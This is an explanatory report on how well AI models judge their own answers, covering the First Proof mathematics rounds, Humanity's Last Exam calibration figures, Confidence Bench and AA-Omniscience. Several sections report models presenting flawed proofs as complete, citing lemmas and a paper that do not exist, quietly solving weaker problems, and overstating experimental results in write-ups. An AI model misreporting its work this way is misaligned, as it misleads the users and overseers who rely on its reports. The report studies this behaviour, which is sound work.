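Rechecking only the answers that graders had marked wrong could miss errors that Astra shared with the experts. Astra and an expert are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance when answers are this hard to guess, but some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, and those tools could have made the same mistake as Astra. Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and accepted the conventions the agents had chosen.

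A strong model's disagreement with the answer key is a good reason to check the key, but the model may still be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges with and without web search. Astra failed four problems without web search and wrongly declared two of them unsolvable.

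## Unpublished research problems, 2026

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, gives AI systems problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. Unlike the physics problems, most require a proof. Nature described the second round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Neither round asked systems to state their confidence as a percentage, so the evidence about confidence is whether a system presented a failed proof as complete, admitted a gap or returned nothing.

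### The first round, February 2026

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posted ten questions on 5 February and released their own solutions on 13 February. Most were lemmas, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. Anyone could take part with any system. The organisers did not check how much people had helped the systems or grade the results.

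OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and published ten attempts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew that judgement for problem 2 and kept it for the other five.

Google DeepMind entered two versions of a research agent called Aletheia, each built on a different Gemini model. Both versions answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, took the better answer to each problem and counted all six as right, though only five of seven experts accepted the answer to problem 8. Before the deadline, the team thought five of the six were right and guessed that the answer to problem 7 was wrong.

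| System | Problems answered | Right | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia A | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| Aletheia B | 6 | 5 (4 without problem 8) | 17% (33%) |
| OpenAI's model | 10 | 5 | 50% |

OpenAI's model, which answered every problem, was wrong more often than Aletheia, as one would expect if Aletheia tended to drop its worst attempts. But the comparison is imprecise, because OpenAI's staff suggested strategies to retry, asked for clarifications after hearing from experts and sometimes chose the best of several attempts, while nobody intervened in Aletheia's work. Some of Aletheia's blanks were also timeouts rather than decisions to abstain. Abstaining had a drawback too, since OpenAI's model solved two of the four problems that Aletheia left blank.

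Feng and colleagues call this self-filtering a key design principle, because mathematicians have little time to check proofs and many would rather have fewer, more reliable ones. As the last check in the filter, Gemini 3 Deep Think graded each candidate as correct, fixable or wrong. It rejected one attempt at problem 3 and graded ten other candidates "correct", which its instructions defined as flawless. Experts judged eight of those ten correct, using a looser standard that allowed minor revisions. In one of the other two, Aletheia B had used an outdated definition of a central term and so answered a different question.

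OpenAI's shortlist was about as accurate, with five of six right, but people had drawn it up. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company was training the model to be rigorous, so that the model could think for many hours and "remain highly confident in its conclusions". That confidence would help users only if it fell when a proof was wrong, and OpenAI gave no figures on whether it did.

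### What the wrong proofs looked like

The best public models did worse. They solved two of the ten problems in the organisers' own tests, and groups of volunteers who linked several models solved only one more, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

Abouzaid and colleagues tested two public models on question 6, which asks whether a certain constant exists for all graphs. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro responded that it could not answer and gave a correct upper limit for the constant instead. Gemini 3.0 Deep Think claimed a proof, but its explanation of how to finish it was very vague.

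Question 2 asks for a single function that works for a whole family of cases. Some attempts found a different function for each case, which is far easier and already well known. In only some of these runs did the model note that it had solved a weaker problem. In several runs on question 5, the model cited lemmas that do not exist, and in one it invented an entire paper.

Aletheia A's failure on problem 7 shows how natural a fatal step can look. The argument uses the Euler characteristic, which for a surface is the number of vertices minus edges plus faces. For a cube:

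8 − 12 + 6 = 2

Sending every point of the cube's surface to the opposite point leaves none in place and swaps the vertices, edges and faces in pairs. Each count must therefore be even, and so must the total. Gluing opposite points together halves every count:

4 − 6 + 3 = 1

Aletheia A relied on the same rule for the space in problem 7. But the counting argument works only for a finite number of pieces. For an infinite space, mathematicians define the Euler characteristic in another way, and the rule can fail. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the problem, describes a space whose Euler characteristic is 1 both before and after the gluing. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls Aletheia's error "highly concealed" and notes that GPT-5.4 had trouble giving a precise refutation, partly because counterexamples are hard to find online.

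Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not on the First Proof team, told Scientific American that models overstate the published results they cite, or bury the crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. In his view, students make errors unintentionally, whereas "the models are not very honest". This can happen without any intent to deceive. If training rewards proofs that look complete to a grader, it will favour errors that graders miss. Abouzaid added that the mistakes are hard to catch because nobody who understood the terms would make them. Referees normally treat fluent technical language as a sign of competence, which misleads them when they read these proofs.

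### The second round, June 2026

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with human proofs of up to eight pages. ChatGPT 5.5 at high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had failed all ten in earlier trials. These trials removed only two candidate problems, so they distorted the results much less than the filter on Humanity's Last Exam did.

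Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The top two ratings counted as a pass. Referees classed an error as minor if they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix it without further review.

OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its strongest public model for mathematics at the time. Three university teams entered harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and have them check each other's work. ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) and the UCLA harness relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

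This table counts the editors' final decisions. A failed solution counts as admitting a gap if their summary says that it did.

| System | Passed | Failures that admitted a gap | Wrong among the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| UCLA harness | 5 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Momus | 1 of 10 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 7 (86%) |

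ProofCouncil gave no answer to problem 6 because of repeated errors in OpenAI's interface. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it on its own, so Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives ProofCouncil's score as six or seven out of ten, and ChatGPT's as four or five, since some answers were close to the pass mark.

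Only five of the 39 solutions had an admitted gap, and all five were wrong. Discarding them would have lowered the share of wrong solutions only from 56% to half. The Princeton team reported that faults during the run had caused Momus's controlling program to insert disclaimers, so some of Momus's admissions may not reflect the model's own judgement. One of its solutions began with a statement that it was partial, but most of it read as if it were complete.

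ProofCouncil's lower error rate came mainly from solving more problems. It passed two that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, although it used the same model for most of its work.

ChatGPT's prompt, which OpenAI supplied, may partly explain its record. The prompt required a complete and rigorous proof, included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", and gave no option to abstain. The grading also gave no credit for candour. Both solutions to problem 4 were rejected, though ProofCouncil had made real progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. ChatGPT had quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that contains no such statement.

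### A claim that went further than the mathematicians

Problem 3 shows that a more modest answer can be better. It involves a set of weights that add up to 1, each switched on independently with probability p. The task is to find all values of p for which the following statement is true for any weights.

P(total of the weights that are on ≥ p) ≥ p

Three equal weights rule out every value between 1/3 and 1/2. With p = 0.4, at least two of the three must be on, and the chance of that is

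3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

which is less than 0.4. Two equal weights rule out everything between 1/2 and 1, because both must be on and p² is less than p. That leaves the range from 0 to 1/3, plus the easy cases 1/2 and 1.

The mathematicians who set the problem suspect the inequality holds for p up to 1/3, but had proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They think proving it for the full range may be about as hard as proving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for a list of special values, such as 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and passed.

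ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a proof for the whole range. Its argument depended on two lemmas that do not appear in the published work it cited for them. The referees noted that a slightly weaker version of one lemma would already imply a form of another open conjecture. The UCLA harness relied on a similar lemma, for which the referees found a counterexample. The routine steps in both proofs were sound, but the lemmas presented as known results contained the whole difficulty of the problem.

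The referees repeatedly found solutions that handled the easy parts in meticulous detail but covered the hardest step with only a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation that did not support it. On problem 5, ChatGPT claimed a complete and unconditional proof, but it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a new method that impressed the referees.

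### Persistence and cost

Abouzaid told Scientific American that a basic model will often avoid an unsolved problem by calling it too hard, or make up a solution. Harnesses get better results by making the model keep working. This could also remove honest refusals, because a system that is not allowed to give up has to submit something.

The cost of the harnesses' attempts gave some indication of failure that their proofs did not. ProofCouncil spent between $36 and $86 on four of the problems it passed, but $951 on problem 4, which it failed. Using cost to predict failure gives an AUROC, calculated from the published figures, of 0.89 for ProofCouncil, 0.84 for the UCLA harness and 0.52, about chance, for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. A harness probably spends more when its internal checks keep finding faults. With at most ten problems per system, these figures are only suggestive, but they fit the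 evidence from coding agents that an outside signal can predict failure better than the model's own statement.

### Inventing a training method

Machine learning experiments return a score, which should make it easier for a model to judge its results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether a model can invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen the paper that introduced it.

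GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both overstated their results in their write-ups. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though the experiments cost thousands of dollars in computing time.

Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it. The test covered only one technique, and it compared claims with results but did not collect probabilities. It still shows that a model can have measurements available and report them inaccurately.

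In another Epoch AI study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that overrates its own work would also be poor at judging when to stop.

### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has solved major open problems since First Proof's first round. In May 2026, for example, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. OpenAI published supporting remarks from several mathematicians alongside the result, according to Slashdot. Successes like this get more attention than failures, so they don't show how often the same models were confidently wrong. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tries to avoid this selection bias by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures.

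Few proofs get such careful attention from specialists. The model can instead write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. A small program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains a formal proof in Lean that an AI system called Aristotle produced in January 2026. It was the first recognised case of AI autonomously solving one of Erdős's problems with no earlier solution in the literature. The formal proof was hard to read, so the paper's author turned it into ordinary prose with ChatGPT's help and checked the text by hand. The correctness of the formal proof doesn't depend on how much confidence Aristotle would have stated, and Lean would have rejected a failed attempt presented as complete.

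Formal checking in Lean would have stopped many of the bad proofs in First Proof. Lean does not accept "standard arguments" as a step, and a citation counts only if somebody has already proved the cited theorem in Lean. ChatGPT's invented theorem on problem 4 and its unsupported lemmas on problem 3 would both have shown up as unproved steps.

A Lean check would not necessarily have caught a correct proof of the wrong statement. On problem 4, the UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one it was asked to prove. On problem 10, Momus made up a definition of the property it had to establish. If a model also writes the formal statement, it can make either mistake there, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, says that a checked proof establishes the formal statement under its stated assumptions,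 but that separate evidence is needed that this statement matches the intended mathematics.

The mismatch can be small. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and a formula that relies on negative values changes meaning without an error message. A translation can also include conditions that contradict each other. For example, the statement "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true only because no such primes exist. Lean would accept a proof of it, and only a person who compared the statement with the original question would notice that it applies to no numbers.

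That comparison is usually much less work than refereeing the proof, since a statement may take a few lines and its proof many pages. It is harder when the statement depends on long chains of definitions, as it would for much of First Proof. Somebody may first have to write those definitions in Lean.

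## Whether newer generations closed the gap, late 2024 to late 2026

When Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) launched in January 2025, no model answered even a tenth of its questions correctly. By November 2026 the leading model answered more than half correctly, and the best models' calibration errors were about half those of the launch models. Calibration error can fall because a model gets better at estimating whether its answers are right, or merely because more of its confident answers are right. Higher accuracy explains most of the fall on HLE, but on an easier test some newer models did get better at estimating whether their answers were right.

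### HLE scores by developer

Frontier models gained 30 percentage points of accuracy on HLE in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. This table gives a selection of the results that Phan and colleagues publish for 55 entries on Scale AI's leaderboard. The two highest-scoring models in November 2026 are in separate rows at the bottom because their names are unconfirmed.

| Developer | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Limit on average confidence |
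|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 94% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 57% | 95% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 20.3% | 34% | 54% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8% | 75% | 83% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.5% | 71% | 83% |
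| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (text-only questions) | 4.7% | 82% | 87% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| Unconfirmed | Highest accuracy | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| Unconfirmed | Second-highest accuracy | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |

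The last column follows from the definition of the RMS calibration error, which is never smaller than average confidence minus accuracy. Therefore

average confidence ≤ accuracy + calibration error

The limits may be slightly too low because of the suspected fault in the program that calculates the error. Han and colleagues published the true averages for four OpenAI models. Each average was 1 to 3 points above its limit, so for these models the limit was also a good estimate of the average.

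Differences of a point or so mean little. In February 2026, Phan and colleagues listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 45.9% accuracy and 50% error, and by May they had changed these figures to 46.4% and 51%.

### Higher accuracy or lower confidence

Google's results look like those of a model whose confidence never changed. A model that stated 95% confidence in every answer and was as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro would have had calibration errors of 73%, 57% and 49%, respectively. The actual errors were 72%, 57% and 51%.

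This is only an inference, because the limit does not rule out lower averages. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro had stated 100% confidence for four fifths of its answers and 0% for the rest, with the same accuracy in both groups. Its average confidence would have been 80%, but its error would still have been about 52%. Such a pattern is unlikely, and the experiment by Wang and colleagues also suggests high confidence, since a related model, Gemini 3 Flash, stated 89% on average for HLE questions.

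Anthropic's models had a lower limit than Google's, but it also hardly changed. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7, accuracy rose by 25 points and calibration error fell by 24. Calibration error in the newer models from Meta and Moonshot AI also fell about as much as their accuracy gains alone would predict, or slightly less.

Between OpenAI's o1 and o3, average confidence fell from 93% to 55%, which reduced the calibration error far more than the rise in accuracy did. GPT-5.4 Pro then answered more than twice as many questions correctly as o3, but its calibration error was 4 points higher. If it had stated o3's average confidence of 55% for every answer, its error would have been only 11%. Its stated confidence must therefore have matched its accuracy less well than a constant 55% would have, most likely because it was too high.

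The same calculation for every leaderboard entry with a calibration error gives these averages:

| Accuracy of the entry | Entries | Average accuracy | Average calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6% | 80% | 86% |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18% | 61% | 79% |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41% | 45% | 86% |

On average, entries in the top group were 35 points more accurate than entries in the bottom group, and their calibration errors were 35 points lower. Across the leaderboard, then, there is no sign that more accurate models state lower confidence on these questions. The middle group has a lower sum partly because it includes o3 and two other entries with unusually low limits. The averages are rough because some developers have many more entries than others.

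Contamination may have contributed to the rise in accuracy, because anyone has been able to download the public questions since January 2025. Memorised answers would lower a model's calibration error without improving its judgement. Scores on the private questions could reveal this, but Phan and colleagues publish none.

### The model with an error of 20%

The model in second place in November 2026 is the clearest exception. It is about as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.5% compared with 46.4%), but its calibration error is 31 points lower. Because the two models' accuracy is nearly equal, the difference must come from the confidence they stated.

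The model's average confidence was at most about 67%. It could have been much lower, because calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model with the same accuracy that stated 26.5% confidence for every answer would also have a calibration error of 20%.

Some models already showed low confidence on HLE in August 2025, when Phan and colleagues' results included o3 and another entry with an accuracy of 19.2% and a calibration error of 39%. Those two still had the lowest limits on confidence on the leaderboard in November 2026. The newer model's error is low partly because it is right nearly half the time, which makes moderate confidence about correct. But its error is also well below the 29% that random confidence would produce at that accuracy.

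An error of 20% still leaves open whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Here are two invented models that both match its published figures:

| | One level of confidence | Two levels of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 66.5% for every answer | 95% for half, 38% for half |
| Accuracy at each level | 46.5% | 75% and 18% |
| Overall accuracy | 46.5% | 46.5% |
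| RMS calibration error | 20% | 20% |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.208 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Only the model with two levels would help a user decide which answers to check. The leaderboard has no AUROC or Brier scores, so it doesn't show which of the two the real model resembles.

The real model also seems to have fewer graded answers than the others. On a test of 2,500 questions, each right answer adds 0.04 points, so no whole number of right answers gives 46.50%. The published margin of error, ±2.00 points, is consistent with about 2,390 graded answers. If the roughly 110 missing answers had all counted as wrong, the model's accuracy would have been about 44.5%.

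Refusals are one possible reason for missing answers. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions in an independent test and still scored 53%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. How a tester treats refusals can have a large effect on calibration. Under HLE's standard grading, where a missing confidence counts as 100%, a model that refused 9% of questions and was perfectly calibrated on the rest could have an error as high as

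√(0.09 × 1²) = 30%

The most accurate model, at 54.8%, had an error of 39%. Its limit of 94% is close to those of the Gemini models, so it could have reached that error by stating about 94% confidence for every answer. Random confidence would have given it a lower error, about 29%.

### ConfidenceBench and better judgement

*Confidence Bench*, the private test of July 2026, offers better evidence of improvement because ffrench-Constant and colleagues published Brier scores for several generations of models. They ran each of the 15 models three times on all 200 questions. Besides the maths and word questions, the test includes puzzles about moving objects and questions that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place, such as what colour a kiosk on a Madrid street corner was on 1 April 2026.

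The last column below gives the Brier skill score, the measure Nel used for KalshiBench, which removes most of the effect of accuracy. Here, a score of 0 is what a model would get by always giving its own overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4 | 0.191 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 14.1 | 0.149 | 0.22 |
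| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 16.9 | 0.251 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 11.0 | 0.183 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6 | 0.145 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 | 0.213 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 8.6 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 18.8 | 0.227 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 | 0.367 | −0.48 |
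| GPT-5 (low effort) | 74.9% | 7.8 | 0.141 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 6.7 | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 75.8% | 7.6 | 0.121 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 9.1 | 0.131 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 8.3 | 0.133 | 0.36 |

The skill score rose with each new version of Opus and Sonnet, and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5, but its Brier score improved from 0.183 to 0.145, so its confidence must have become more informative, better calibrated or both.

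Some of this improvement may only be a better sense of which kinds of question are hard. The volunteer who took the test got 92% of the puzzles about objects right, 88% of the maths, 56% of the word questions and 28% of the unanswerable ones. Somebody who stated only those percentages as their confidence, without knowing which individual answers were wrong, would get a skill score of 0.30, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6. Confidence based only on the type of question would be of little use to someone who wants to know whether a model has solved a particular hard maths problem.

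The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, almost the same as the two best models'. This is a weak human baseline because it comes from one person who had a minute per question, and because the published accuracies conflict. The overall figure is 70.5%, but the four categories average 66%.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst by a wide margin, although it was among Google's newest models. Its stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy was about the same at both levels. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated. But they had no older Flash-Lite model for comparison, so the result may reflect the kind of model more than its generation.

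They also conclude that more reasoning effort improves calibration. The GPT-5 results support this only between low and standard effort. High effort was slightly worse than standard, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, and all three settings had similar ECEs. Model size also had a less consistent effect than they suggest, since the smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano had better Brier scores than the full model at low effort.

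### One model, underconfident and overconfident

Claude Opus 4.6 was modestly underconfident on all four types of question in *Confidence Bench*. Its ECE of 6.9 points means its average confidence was between 69% and 76%.

Opus 4.6 was overconfident on HLE. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty questions, its accuracy rose by 8 points and its calibration error fell by 8 points, whereas the error of a generally underconfident model would have risen. Its average confidence on HLE could have been as high as 80%. If it was near 80%, the model was at least as confident on HLE, where it got a third of the answers right, as on an exam where it got three quarters right. This would be the hard-easy effect that appeared in LifeEval, and a user with a very hard problem would see only the overconfidence.

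Other tests have also found underconfidence in recent models. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) describes work with Princeton colleagues on a test of general reasoning and web search. After each attempt, the model rated its chance of success from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku were overconfident at every level of confidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were generally underconfident. GPT-5.4's underconfidence was severe, with answers it rated at 25% being right about 75% of the time.

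Kirgis suspects that developers noticed the earlier overconfidence and overcorrected. No training experiment supports this yet, and underconfidence would not mean that models judge their own answers better. If a developer simply lowered every confidence level a model states, the model would be underconfident on easy tests but might still be overconfident on very hard ones.

GPT-5.4's behaviour also makes GPT-5.4 Pro's result on HLE harder to interpret. The two models are closely related, so some of the Pro model's 38% calibration error may come from giving too little confidence to right answers. The published figure does not separate underconfidence from overconfidence.

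### Abstaining on AA-Omniscience

A model can also act on its doubts by leaving a question unanswered, which HLE does not allow. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets models abstain. It has two main measures of reliability:

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that were not right

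The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so under the rule Kalai and colleagues describe, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

In early November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These two figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong, and mostly abstained on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. It must therefore have got about 22% wrong, which is a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Fable knew more of the answers, but when it did not know one, it usually gave a wrong answer anyway. (Its entry allowed another model to take over some questions, so not every answer was necessarily its own.)

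Caution alone can produce a low hallucination rate, just as it can produce a low calibration error on a very hard exam. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably abstained on nearly everything, had the lowest rate, 1%. By November, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. It ranked third at best on net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is more impressive because it combined a low rate with high accuracy.

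The Gemini 4 results are a change from earlier in the year. In March, Kirgis noted that more capable models tended to hallucinate more on this test, and that GPT-5.4 hallucinated more than GPT-5.2. Among the models Artificial Analysis listed in the spring, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%. The rates are not strictly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Still, two of Google's newest models now had the lowest rates of all, whereas several earlier generations had seemed to state about 95% confidence on HLE regardless of their accuracy.

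Contamination is unlikely to explain these scores. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions, the net scores differed by 0.2 points on average and had a correlation of 0.991. But the test covers established facts, and a model that has learned to recognise when it has never seen a fact can still fail to notice a false step in a new proof.

### System cards and missing confidence figures

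In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's behaviour, Anthropic says that hallucination was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. According to a summary by hugobowne in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the card for Claude Mythos Preview reports the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. Anthropic's definition of honesty there includes calibration, which means expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low.

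These statements fit the trend in *Confidence Bench*, but they are not measurements of calibration error. A model can hallucinate less because it has learned more facts, abstains more often, or ignores fewer warning signs in its own reasoning. Only some of these changes would make a stated confidence of 90% more trustworthy.

Confidence figures are missing for several of the newest models. Phan and colleagues' leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 46.1% accuracy and another entry at 30.1%, both without a calibration error. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which measures only accuracy, put Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% on the text-only questions in August 2026. In October, Scale Labs listed Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2% on HLE-Diamond, the refined set of 1,000 questions, also without a calibration error. It is therefore unclear whether the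 Gemini 4 models that readily abstain on factual questions also state lower confidence on hard ones.

HLE is also becoming less useful for detecting overconfidence. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, and GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 72.2%. At Fable's accuracy, a model that stated 95% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of only about 15%, lower than any on the original exam's leaderboard, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

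Very low success rates now appear on other kinds of test. Kirgis reported in March 2026 that the best model solved 8.3% of the problems in OpenAI's internal collection of research engineering problems, each of which had delayed a real project by more than a day. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents paid remote work to complete, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 21.25% in October, according to Scale Labs. Neither result includes a measure of the models' confidence, but an agent that expected to succeed 95% of the time on the Remote Labor Index would be overconfident by about 74 points.
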